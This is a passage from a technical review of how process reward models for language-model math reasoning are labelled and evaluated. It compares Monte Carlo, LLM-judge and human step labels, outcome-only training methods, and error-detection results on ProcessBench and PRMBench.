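Checks outside mathematics give mixed results. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests verifiers for agents that use software tools. A panel of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted on whether one action was strictly better than another in the same situation. The team kept pairs that all three approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the split votes. Human judgements agreed with the labels on 96% of 100 randomly chosen verified pairs. The panel had already removed many doubtful pairs, so this figure is weak evidence of how accurate a single judge would be on unfiltered data.

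*PRO-Step* (2026) used QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before it answers. The research team checked 50 trajectories and agreed with 84% of the labels. A second audit compared the labels with a frontier model's labels using kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps.

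For reasoning steps, the judge had to decide whether the text offered "new useful information", and the paper attributes the low agreement to how subjective that question is. Reasoning steps made up just 10% of the audit, so the 0.12 is a rough estimate. But they are the steps most like those in a mathematical trace, and the low agreement on them isn't visible in the overall 84%.

### One set of solutions with two kinds of label

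The best evidence comparing the label sources comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions, written by Qwen2-Math-Instruct models, in two ways. For the Monte Carlo labels, which were hard labels, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models wrote eight continuations from each step. For the judge labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, read the solutions.

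The team trained one PRM on each set of labels, a third on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K, and a fourth on the published *Math-Shepherd* data. The table gives each PRM's first-error F1 on the four parts of *ProcessBench*, which range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). The last column shows the share of problems on which the PRM chose a correct answer from eight candidates, averaged over seven test sets.

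| Training labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

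The judge labels beat the team's Monte Carlo labels by 6.4 points of F1, but the verifier trained on judge labels was hardly better at finding errors. Averaged over the four parts, it located the first error in 31.1% of flawed solutions, compared with 30.6% for the Monte Carlo verifier. It was much better at recognizing sound solutions, passing 96.6% of them, compared with 64.7% for the Monte Carlo verifier. The verifier trained on human labels located the first error in 41.7% of flawed solutions and passed 89.8% of sound ones.

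The Monte Carlo verifier located more errors on easy problems and the judge-trained one located more on hard problems, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo verifier located 62.3% of the errors and the judge-trained one 44.0%. On the two olympiad sets, the Monte Carlo verifier located about 12% and the judge-trained one 22% to 25%. This is consistent with completers often failing on hard problems even when they start from correct steps.

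The verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels had the opposite fault. It passed 95.3% of sound solutions but located only 19.2% of the errors. Both sets of labels came from Monte Carlo methods, but with different solvers, completers and problems. A developer therefore can't assume that Monte Carlo labels will lead mainly to misses or mainly to false alarms.

The three main verifiers ranked in the opposite order in the Best-of-8 test, which counts only final answers, but the differences were small. The Monte Carlo verifier and the one trained on human labels were one percentage point apart, and about 0.7 of that point came from a single test set, Minerva Math. Choosing the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2%, better than any of the four verifiers.

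The scoring method may also have hurt the Monte Carlo verifier's performance. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, but found that verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels did better with the last step's score alone. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one worked well for verifiers trained on human and judge labels.

### Keeping the solutions on which both methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods in a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge put the first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. A PRM trained on this smaller set did much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The Best-of-8 results barely changed.

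A calculation with invented numbers shows why it helps to keep only the solutions where the Monte Carlo and judge labels agree. In a flawed solution of ten steps, a labeller can place the error at any step or find no error, so one verdict is right and ten are wrong. Suppose the Monte Carlo labels are right 50% of the time and the judge labels 60% of the time, independently. Both are right in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases. If their mistakes are spread evenly over the ten wrong verdicts, they agree on a wrong one in only 0.5 × 0.4 / 10 = 2% of cases. The filter then keeps 32% of the solutions, and 94% of those have the right label.

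Now suppose that whenever either method fails, it does so by finding no error. Both methods then agree on that wrong verdict in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of cases. The filter keeps half the solutions, and only 60% of those have the right label. Consensus filtering therefore gives little protection against misses that both methods share. The face-mask solution is a likely example, because its bad line passes Monte Carlo labelling and a careless judge would pass it too.

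The filter also tends to discard solutions in which an error is easy to repair. The judge marks the step as wrong, but the completer recovers from the error, so the step's Monte Carlo label is "right". Losing these examples matters little when solvers rarely correct themselves, but the filter would remove much of the relevant training data for a verifier meant to grade long traces full of corrections.

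The team next applied the filter to 3 million samples, which left 1.5 million, and compared hard and soft labels. The two did not differ significantly before filtering, but hard labels did substantially better afterward on both *ProcessBench* and Best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a fraction adds noise. They also point out that eight continuations give only a crude estimate of the fraction.

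The filter probably makes the difference between hard and soft labels larger. In the filtered data, the judge has approved every step before the agreed error. If only one of eight continuations from such a step succeeded, its hard label is 1 but its soft label is 0.125, so soft labels train the PRM to score an approved step almost as low as a wrong one. This may be why the result differs from that of Google's OmegaPRM experiments, in which soft labels did better than hard ones without any judge.

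Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the eight continuations should have to succeed before a step counts as right. Requiring only one worked best, and results got worse as the requirement rose. The two steps from the earlier calculation, a correct one with a 10% success rate and a wrong one with 30%, show how a stricter rule can do more harm than good. Requiring two successes instead of one lowers the wrong step's chance of passing from 94% to 74%, but it lowers the correct step's chance from 57% to 19%.

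The best threshold may differ for other completers and tasks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) labels the reasoning of a model that writes tests to expose bugs in code. It usually compares a step's success rate with that of the reasoning before it. For a first step, or where the earlier success rate was zero, it requires at least half the continuations to succeed.

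The 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released was trained on the filtered 1.5 million samples with hard labels and reached an average F1 of 73.5. The judge that helped label its data scored 61.2 when prompted as a critic. So a verifier can outperform the judge it learned from, at least when a second method has screened the judge's labels. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because in the smaller experiment the filtered labels did no better than the judge's labels. The final training set was also more than four times as large as the one in that experiment and included solutions from newer solvers.

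### How far the ranking holds

Only the comparison between judge and Monte Carlo labels was properly controlled, because those two verifiers trained on the same solutions. For the human labels, the problems, the solver and the method of choosing solutions were all different. OpenAI had picked wrong solutions that its PRM scored highly, and its simulation suggests that such examples improve a verifier more than random ones do. The human-trained verifier's lead may come as much from this selection as from the quality of the labels.

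The sample counts aren't comparable either. PRM800K contains about 100,000 solutions, so its 264,000 samples can't each be a separate, complete solution. This weakens the claim that human labels gave the best results with the least data.

The experiment also tested only one judge, and the solvers, completers, judge and verifiers were all Qwen models. The solutions were short compared with current reasoning traces, so the ranking may not hold for those longer traces.

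*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* agrees with the Qwen team that raw Monte Carlo labels are poor and that a language model can improve them, but its Best-of-8 results differ from the Qwen team's. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the solver, the paper's verifier trained on raw labels chose the right answer 71.5% of the time, averaged over four test sets. This rose to 74.7% after a judge filtered out successes due to self-correction, and to 75.9% after suspect labels were replaced. The verifiers that located errors better also chose better answers, so the reversed order that Zhang and colleagues found does not always hold. The best of the three verifiers only matched a majority vote, which scored 75.8%.

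A result from Ding and colleagues challenges the ranking more directly, because their denoised labels involved neither a judge nor human labelling. A PRM trained on 101,000 samples labelled by a 1.5-billion-parameter completer came close to one trained on PRM800K. Adding samples from a 7-billion-parameter model raised its F1 to 59.1, above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues report for PRM800K. Both versions beat the PRM800K verifier in Best-of-N tests. The lead in F1 is small, and some of it may come from training on solutions by newer models, but the result is still good evidence that carefully chosen Monte Carlo labels can train a verifier as well as PRM800K's human labels can.

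Monte Carlo labels also did better in the bug-finding study. Reviewers checked 450 step labels and kept 404, or 89.8%, far above the 61.0% to 66.5% agreement that other researchers found on PRM800K. But the chains averaged only three labelled steps, and the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which tends to raise agreement.

### Where judges go wrong

The Qwen team's judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, missed many errors on *ProcessBench*. It located the first error in 62.8% of flawed GSM8K solutions but only 36.6% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. It accepted more than 90% of the error-free solutions in every part of the benchmark. The judge will therefore seldom label a correct step as wrong, but on hard problems it will often label a wrong step as correct or put the error in the wrong place. The verifier trained on its labels had the same bias, but more strongly.

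A judge is most likely to fail on problems it can't solve. The solver discussed earlier, for example, treated 481 as prime while looking for the prime factors of 10101. If the judge also treats 481 as prime, nothing in its prompt will correct it. Monte Carlo labelling checks final answers against an answer key. A completer that keeps the false claim will add 3 and 481 to get 484, while the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40. All its continuations fail, so the step gets the label "wrong". Monte Carlo labelling can therefore catch an error that the solver, completer and judge all make, as long as the error changes the final answer.

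Shared mistakes are a particular concern when the judge and solver come from the same model family, since they may have learned from similar data. The Qwen experiment can't show how common such mistakes were, because it had no judge from another family for comparison.

A judge that is better at mathematics doesn't necessarily help. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialised mathematics model, scored 45.5 as a critic, compared with 61.2 for the general model of the same size. It passed nearly all sound solutions but located fewer than one in five errors on the olympiad problems.

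Other judges are too strict. On OlympiadBench, an early version of QwQ-32B located 61.4% of the errors, compared with 38.7% for the Qwen team's judge. But it accepted only 54.6% of the sound solutions, while the Qwen team's judge accepted 92.6%. A verifier trained on labels from such a strict judge would learn to reject much correct reasoning.

The best critic in the Qwen team's tests was OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. It scored 87.9, and on Omni-MATH it located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions. The 46.5 in the main comparison therefore comes from a single, rather weak judge, and a stronger one would probably have widened the gap with Monte Carlo labels.

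### What the labels cost

A judge can label a whole solution in one pass, so the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to the solution's length. If it writes 100 tokens of analysis for each 100-token step, it writes 1,000 tokens for a 10-step solution and 20,000 for a 200-step trace. On the assumptions used earlier, full Monte Carlo labelling takes 36,000 tokens for the 10-step solution and 16 million for the 200-step trace.

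A 72-billion-parameter judge needs roughly ten times as much computing per token as a 7-billion-parameter completer. Even so, the judge would use about 3.5 times less computing on the short solution and about 80 times less on the long one, not counting the computing needed for reading. Binary search would remove much of the difference, and a judge that reasons at length about each step would need more computing.

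Developers can also save money by labelling fewer solutions. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) first had a PRM score the solutions and dropped those on which the PRM's predictions were confident and stable. QwQ-32B then labelled only the remaining 563,030, which cut the labelling cost by 47%.

For PRM800K, OpenAI instead selected solutions that the PRM rated highly even though their answers were wrong. A filter based only on confidence would discard many of these, because a PRM can be confident and mistaken. An answer key is therefore useful even when people or judges provide the labels, since it shows where a confident verifier has missed an error.

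The table compares the three sources as the studies above used them.

| Source | What the label measures | What it needs | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | How often a completer reaches the right answer from this step | An answer key and a completer that can solve some of the problems | Accepts errors that the completer repairs; rejects correct steps in hard problems | No reader, but many continuations; grows with about the square of trace length, or much more slowly with binary search |
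| Judge | Whether a language model finds fault with the step under its instructions | A model that can follow the problem; an answer key is optional | Misses errors in hard problems; some judges reject sound steps | One written analysis per solution; grows roughly in line with trace length |
| Human | Whether a trained person accepts the step under the labelling rules | Screened labellers, clear instructions and regular checks; PRM800K also supplied the final answer | Lapses of attention and disagreement over borderline steps | Usually the highest per label; grows with the time needed to read the trace |

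## Can a verifier learn to grade steps without step labels?

All three sources of step labels get harder to use as solvers improve. Experts read slowly, especially when checking long traces on advanced problems. Monte Carlo labelling needs a known answer, which new problems often lack. A judge may be weaker than the solver it grades. Four methods published since late 2025 are designed to avoid these limits. Two learn only from whether each solution's final answer is right, so they need an answer key but no step labels. The other two need no key and rely on the mathematics a language model has already learned. All four beat their main baselines at finding errors in short solutions.

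### The forerunner: implicit rewards

Researchers were already deriving step scores from outcome labels before these four methods. In an implicit process reward model, developers train one copy of a language model to grade complete solutions and keep a second copy unchanged for reference. The score of step t is

r_t = β log [π(step t) / π_ref(step t)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the reference copy give to the step after everything before it, and β is a constant. The solution's score is the sum of its step scores. Training raises this sum for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. PRIME, a method from 2025, uses such scores as rewards while a solver trains.

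Jia and colleagues object that, with summed step scores, a wrong answer lowers the scores of the sound steps before the error as much as the score of the error itself. When they trained an implicit model on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions, its average first-error F1 on *ProcessBench* was 32.5, far below the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels.

### Learning from the outcome which prefix went wrong

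Jia and colleagues' own method, Learnable Credit Assignment (LCA), combines the prefix rule with multiple instance learning. Under the prefix rule, once a prefix of a solution contains an error, every longer prefix does too. Multiple instance learning is a technique for data in which only groups of items have labels. For example, a pathologist may label a tissue slide "abnormal" without marking the abnormal spot. In LCA, the group, or "bag", is the set of all prefixes of one solution, and its label is 1 if the final answer is wrong.

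In the five-step algebra solution with x = 2 in step 2 and a final answer of 8, there are 31 ways to mark at least one of the five prefixes as wrong. The constraint that every prefix after the first wrong one must also be wrong reduces these to five, one for each step where the first error could occur. This solution alone doesn't show the verifier which of the five is right. Other solutions to the same problem also begin with 3x = 9 and reach the right answer, which is evidence that the first step is correct.

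LCA turns the prefix scores p_1 to p_T, which are error probabilities, into one prediction for the whole solution:

p̂ = w_1 p_1 + … + w_T p_T, with w_t = e^(p_t/α) / (e^(p_1/α) + … + e^(p_T/α)).

Prefixes with higher error scores get more weight. A small α puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a large α brings p̂ close to a plain average. The training loss is −log p̂ for a wrong answer and −log(1 − p̂) for a right one.

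Suppose the verifier gives 0.1 to prefixes it accepts and 0.9 to those it rejects, with α = 1. The loss covers the failed solution and one sound five-step solution. Both have the same first step, which must get the same score in each. For each step where the verifier could start rejecting, the table gives the total loss under LCA and under a simpler method that uses only the highest score.

| Error switches on at | p̂, failed solution | p̂, sound solution | Loss with LCA | Loss with highest score only |
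|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 2.41 |
| Step 2 (x = 2) | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Step 3 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Step 4 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Step 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.06 | 0.21 |

LCA's loss is lowest at step 2, where the error is. The simpler method rules out step 1 but doesn't distinguish among the other four steps. Jia and colleagues tried the simpler method first, but their verifier became an outcome reward model, soon giving scores near zero to every prefix except the last.

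Without the sound solution in this example, the loss would be lowest with the error at step 1. LCA therefore needs correct steps to appear often enough in successful solutions, and the paper's proof that the method can recover the true labels includes a condition of this kind. On problems that the solver almost never gets right, a verifier has little evidence that the early steps were correct.

Jia and colleagues trained LCA on the *Math-Shepherd* solutions without their Monte Carlo step labels. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model, LCA reached an average F1 of 40.2. Training on hard Monte Carlo labels gave 27.8, and the next-best method, which ranks steps using Monte Carlo estimates, reached 38.1. LCA's lead came from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH it located only 11.3% of the errors, and several other methods had a higher F1. The team chose α by comparing 20 values on the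 MATH part of *ProcessBench*, so the method used a few human step labels, though not for training.

A cleaner experiment gave much better results. The team took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K and kept only whether each contained an error. A verifier based on Qwen3-4B and trained on these labels reached an F1 of 64.3, close to that of one trained on the full step labels. In a similar test on questions from 14 subjects, including law and chemistry, LCA scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for full step supervision. One accurate label per solution can therefore replace most of the step labels. But in both tests, the labels came from people or models that had already judged the steps, and an answer key can't supply such labels.

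### Rewarding only the verdict on the answer

A language model that has to decide whether an answer is right often checks the steps along the way. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this behavior in a training method called TIPS. The verifier reads a solution in numbered paragraphs, reasons about it in writing, and labels each paragraph 1 or 0. It then predicts whether the answer is right and is rewarded only for this prediction.

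The verifier writes several responses for each solution. A response gets 1 if it predicts the outcome correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the training algorithm then subtracts the group's average. If three out of eight responses are right, those three get 0.625 each and the other five get −0.375 each. Training then makes every word of those three responses more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. A response that found the real error is more likely to predict the outcome correctly, so good checking should become more common even though training directly rewards only the prediction.

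The team trained on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. This raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2, above GPT-5.4-Instruct prompted as a critic (79.4) but below o1-mini (87.9). The F1 of the non-reasoning version rose from 63.8 to 77.7. That version scored 61.7 when trained on denoised Monte Carlo labels instead, and implicit rewards gave 41.5 even with 197,000 solutions.

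Written reasoning was essential to the gain. Training added 13.9 points when the non-reasoning model reasoned in writing before giving labels, but only 0.7 when it gave labels alone. The gain did not come simply from better mathematics, since the non-reasoning model scored the same as before on problems from the 2026 AIME competition and slightly worse on a second competition. The reasoning model gained 25 points from 3,200 examples, which suggests that it could already check steps and that training made it do so consistently.

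Two annotators with PhD-level training read the non-reasoning verifier's verdicts on 60 solutions. The verifier correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 47 of them, and its explanation was also accurate in 38 of those 47. But the better step grading hardly improved the verifier's choice of answers. In a Best-of-8 test, the trained reasoning model chose a correct answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the untrained one.

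Fan and colleagues explain the transfer with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is how much information the written reasoning Z adds about the step labels Y, beyond what the model's first reading R contains. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D after that first reading. H_b(P_e) grows with the verifier's error rate P_e when P_e is below one half, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were also known. So if the outcome is hard to guess from the first reading, the verifier usually predicts it correctly, and the step labels determine it, the written reasoning must add information about the step labels.

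The right side of the inequality can't exceed one bit, because an outcome is either right or wrong. One bit is enough to say that an error exists somewhere, but locating the first error among ten steps, or finding none, can take log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that TIPS verifiers find the right step. The evidence that they do comes from the *ProcessBench* results.

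With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, the verifier's outcome predictions improved quickly, but its F1 peaked early and then fell. A verifier can predict outcomes without checking any step, for instance by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. A version of the same model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved at both tasks. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start getting shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

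TIPS helped less with AI agents that search the web or use software tools. It raised accuracy at finding an agent's first error by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three base models. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then no visible step is clearly wrong.

### Voting among repeated checks

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) still produces step labels, but it uses more computation on a judge instead of an answer key. Qwen3-32B checks each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decides whether each step is correct. The team then keeps for training one written check that agrees with the vote on every step. With 8,000 problems and eight solutions to each, this takes about a million checks.

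Voting removes careless mistakes when the judge is right more often than not, but it reinforces systematic ones. If each check has a 70% chance of judging a step correctly, independently of the others, the majority of 16 is right about 95% of the time (with ties settled at random). If the chance is only 40%, because the error is subtle, the majority is right about 21% of the time.

The careless mistakes seem to have been common. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The voted labels matched theirs on 89% of the steps, and labels from a single check matched on 76%. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained on the voted labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for one trained on single checks. Voting still helped when a weaker judge, the same size as the verifier, did the checking (65.1 against 61.8). This matters for grading solvers when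 no stronger judge is available, although the judge here was at least as large as the solver.

Rahman and colleagues also tried giving the judge the right answer. With one check per solution, the resulting verifier had an F1 of 66.4, better than single checks without the answer but slightly worse than voting. They think the answer biased the judge, which passed flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in those that didn't.

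### Training on the model's own probabilities

The method with the least supervision uses neither an answer key nor written verdicts. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, insert a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model gives to each mark. For a possible first error at step j, the score is

S(j) = log p_1(+) + … + log p_(j−1)(+) + log p_j(−).

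Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5 after three steps. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The probability is 0.10 for step 1 and 0.18 for step 3, and the remaining 0.18 is the probability that there is no error.

Scoring one solution at a time is unreliable, so the method joins several marked solutions into one text. The marks on earlier solutions then act as examples for later ones, and a set of marks scores well only if they are plausible together under the model. uPRM, a PRM built on the same model, learns to propose the marks with the highest joint score. Marking every solution the same way also looks consistent, so the method needs a correction for this.

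With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, uPRM averaged about 48 on *ProcessBench*, while the same model scoring each solution separately averaged about 37. That baseline is weak, because Rahman and colleagues report that the same model scored 52.2 as an ordinary critic. uPRM takes less compute to run than a critic, but it hasn't been shown to find more errors than its base model can find by reasoning in words.

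In Best-of-8 tests, uPRM picked correct answers 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels. The eight other PRMs in the test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test is weak evidence of which PRM grades steps best. Gadetsky and colleagues take the result as evidence that a verifier can be useful without locating errors precisely. uPRM also depended partly on human judgement. It was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels, but OpenAI had used earlier human labels to choose those solutions.

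### When the answer is right and a step is wrong

LCA, TIPS and implicit rewards all assume that a solution's outcome is evidence about its steps. The outcome is misleading in the face-mask solution, where a false claim about the number of days still leads to the right answer. LCA treats every prefix of this solution as sound, so training lowers the error score of the prefix with the false claim. Training also lowers the score of the prefix with x = 2 when a solver writes x = 2, corrects it and answers 15. That prefix then appears in both correct and incorrect solutions, which weakens the evidence that the error is at step 2.

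TIPS has a related problem. A response that spots the false claim and concludes that the answer is wrong gets no reward. A response that predicts that the answer is right gets a reward of 1, whether or not it spots the claim. Training therefore discourages the natural inference that a bad step leads to a bad answer, and it never rewards finding the bad step itself.

Jia and colleagues measured the effect on LCA by replacing up to 20% of the sound solutions in their PRM800K experiment with flawed ones still labelled "correct". F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The 20% rate is realistic for short solutions, since it matches what Uesato and colleagues found for a solver trained only on answers. But the test probably understates the effect. The added solutions contained ordinary errors, which the verifier could still learn to recognise from other solutions labelled "wrong". In practice, the errors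 behind right answers are often of particular kinds, such as slips that cancel out or that the solver later repairs, and checking against an answer key misses these far more consistently.

ScalePRM and uPRM avoid this problem because they never use the outcome. If their model can detect that there aren't two days in a day, it can reject the claim whatever the final answer is. But like any judge without an answer key, they have no other way to catch errors that their model misses.

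### How long the solutions were

None of the four teams showed that its method works on long reasoning traces. LCA's solutions rarely had more than a few dozen steps, and Jia and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would work with hundreds. Its formula suggests that length would be a problem. Suppose the verifier scores correct steps 0.1 and wrong steps 0.9, with α = 1. A solution whose only error is in the last of five steps gets a p̂ of 0.39, but if the error is in the last of 200 steps, p̂ is 0.11, so the verifier would have a large loss even though it graded every step correctly. A smaller α reduces the problem but brings the method closer to using only the highest score, which failed. For self-correction, Jia and colleagues propose deleting whatever the solver has withdrawn and grading what remains, but they haven't tested this.

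Fan and colleagues let their verifier write up to 16,000 tokens, but they used it on the short solutions in *ProcessBench* and on records of agents at work. ScalePRM was trained on step-by-step solutions from a non-reasoning model. When the team later used it to train a solver, with responses limited to 2,048 tokens, some solutions grew from about 20 steps to about 40, and the verifier began to mark very few steps as wrong. Training uPRM requires fitting several solutions into one text. Ten traces of 20,000 tokens each would take 200,000 tokens, far more than its base model can read at once.

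Longer traces would also make outcome labels less informative. A solver that routinely checks its work may write several wrong steps and retract them all before reaching the right answer. If most successful traces look like this, the share of "correct" labels that go to traces with errors will be well above the 20% that Jia and colleagues tested.

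## Which errors do step verifiers miss in ordinary solutions?

Most open process reward models (PRMs) released up to early 2025 missed more than half of the wrong steps in short, direct solutions. They were especially weak on steps that omit a necessary condition, and several did worse when flawed reasoning led to a right answer. Reasoning models used as critics found far more errors. The evidence comes mainly from two mathematics benchmarks, *ProcessBench* and *PRMBench*.

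### How experts labelled ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues released *ProcessBench* in December 2024, and it is still the usual test of whether a verifier can locate an error. It contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, then had people with doctoral-level training in mathematics look for the first wrong step in each.

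Three experts read every solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. The team discarded solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, along with a much smaller number that reached a wrong answer but in which the experts found no error. Together, these filters removed about 30% of solutions. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, these experts could see a reference solution. Without one, they had hesitated over competition problems, even though they only had to check the reasoning.

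| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in a flawed solution | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| First three experts agreed, flawed solutions | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three experts agreed, sound solutions | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that the team kept. Even among these, the first three experts often disagreed about where a flawed olympiad solution went wrong. Few solutions were long, and even on OlympiadBench, which had the longest, only about 9% had fifteen or more steps.

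### Right answers that rest on wrong steps

The last row of the table shows how often solutions with right answers contain bad reasoning. The experts found a wrong step in 521 of these 1,700 solutions. The share rose with difficulty for all the solvers, and no solver was much worse than the others.

The instructions count a missing justification as an error, as well as a false statement, and the experts didn't record which kind they found. The 51.8% on Omni-MATH therefore doesn't show how many of those solutions contain a false statement. For example, a solver that guesses the largest possible value from a few small cases may be right without having proved it. The figure also describes solvers from 2024, which were weak on olympiad problems.

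Zhang and colleagues used these 521 solutions to test whether PRMs detect a wrong step when the final answer is right. Every open PRM they tested located fewer than half of the errors on average, except the two they were releasing, which averaged 53.9% (7 billion parameters) and 58.1% (72 billion parameters). These averages weight each part of the benchmark equally, although GSM8K contributes only seven cases. Skywork-PRM-7B averaged 27.8% largely because it caught four of those seven, but it caught only about 17% of all 521.

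A low detection rate could mean that a right answer misleads the verifier, or that the verifier is bad at finding errors in general. The paper also reports each PRM's accuracy on all flawed solutions, so we can subtract the right-answer cases and compare them with the wrong-answer cases that remain. The table averages the results over MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and leaves out the seven GSM8K cases.

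| PRM | First error located, right answer | First error located, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14% | 16% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 18% | 27% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 37% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 58% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68% | 69% |

Skywork and Eurus detect errors eight or nine points less often when the solution's final answer is right, but this makes little difference for the other four verifiers. Most of the missed errors in right-answer solutions therefore reflect a general weakness at finding errors. Missed errors matter more in these solutions than in wrong-answer ones, because a developer with an answer key can already reject a solution whose answer is wrong. In the face-mask problem, the answer is right despite a bad step, so only the verifier can catch the error.

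### Verifiers that grade the answer

Some PRMs' scores depend heavily on the last step, where the solver states its answer. Zhang and colleagues used several PRMs to score solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and recorded which step got the lowest score. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of the solutions. If every step of an eight-step solution were equally likely to score lowest, that figure would be 12.5%. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's own PRMs.

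The lowest step score decides a solution's rank under minimum scoring and strongly affects the product of the step scores. If the lowest score usually falls on the last step, a PRM is often ranking solutions by their answers, as an outcome reward model does, even though it appears to combine judgements of every step.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers tuning PRMs to do well in Best-of-N tests, but the training labels could produce it without any such tuning. After the last step there is nothing left to complete, so its Monte Carlo label depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose a solver makes a mistake that the completer can usually repair, but the solver continues to a wrong answer. The labels then stay high until late in the solution and end at zero. A PRM that has learned these labels accurately should give the last step the lowest score. EurusPRM's implicit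 rewards also come from outcome labels.

An outcome reward model can even locate errors about as well as some PRMs. The Qwen team cut each solution after every step and had its outcome model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, grade the pieces. The model's average first-error F1 was 38.9, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and 31.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2. The comparison shows how little these PRMs had gained from step scores, but it doesn't show that outcome training is better, because the outcome model was about ten times their size.

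### Why Best-of-N results look better than the step grading

Best-of-N counts only final answers, so it can rank an accurate step verifier below one that doesn't check the steps. Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to an olympiad problem. Two reach the right answer, each through a false step, and six reach wrong answers. A perfect step verifier rejects all eight, so if it has to pick one, its choice is arbitrary and is right a quarter of the time. A verifier that doesn't check the steps but picks a solution with the right answer half the time scores twice as well, although it would be useless for finding the false steps.

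This could help explain why the Best-of-8 order was reversed in the Qwen team's comparison of label sources. The three verifiers' ranking on the right-answer cases from *ProcessBench* was also the reverse of their Best-of-8 ranking. But the Best-of-8 differences were small, and error detection and Best-of-8 selection can improve together. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the highest first-error F1 and the highest Best-of-8 score among the PRMs of its size.

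*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared seven PRMs' Best-of-8 accuracy with their scores on its error-detection benchmark. The rank correlation, measured by Somers' D, was −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest error-detection score, 47.0, but chose the right answer 74.3% of the time, against 73.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 65.5 on error detection. Because the seven Best-of-8 results lie within 2.4 points of one another, the near-zero correlation is weak evidence that detecting errors and choosing right answers are unrelated abilities, and better evidence that Best-of-8 doesn't distinguish between these PRMs.

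#### Choosing by the last step

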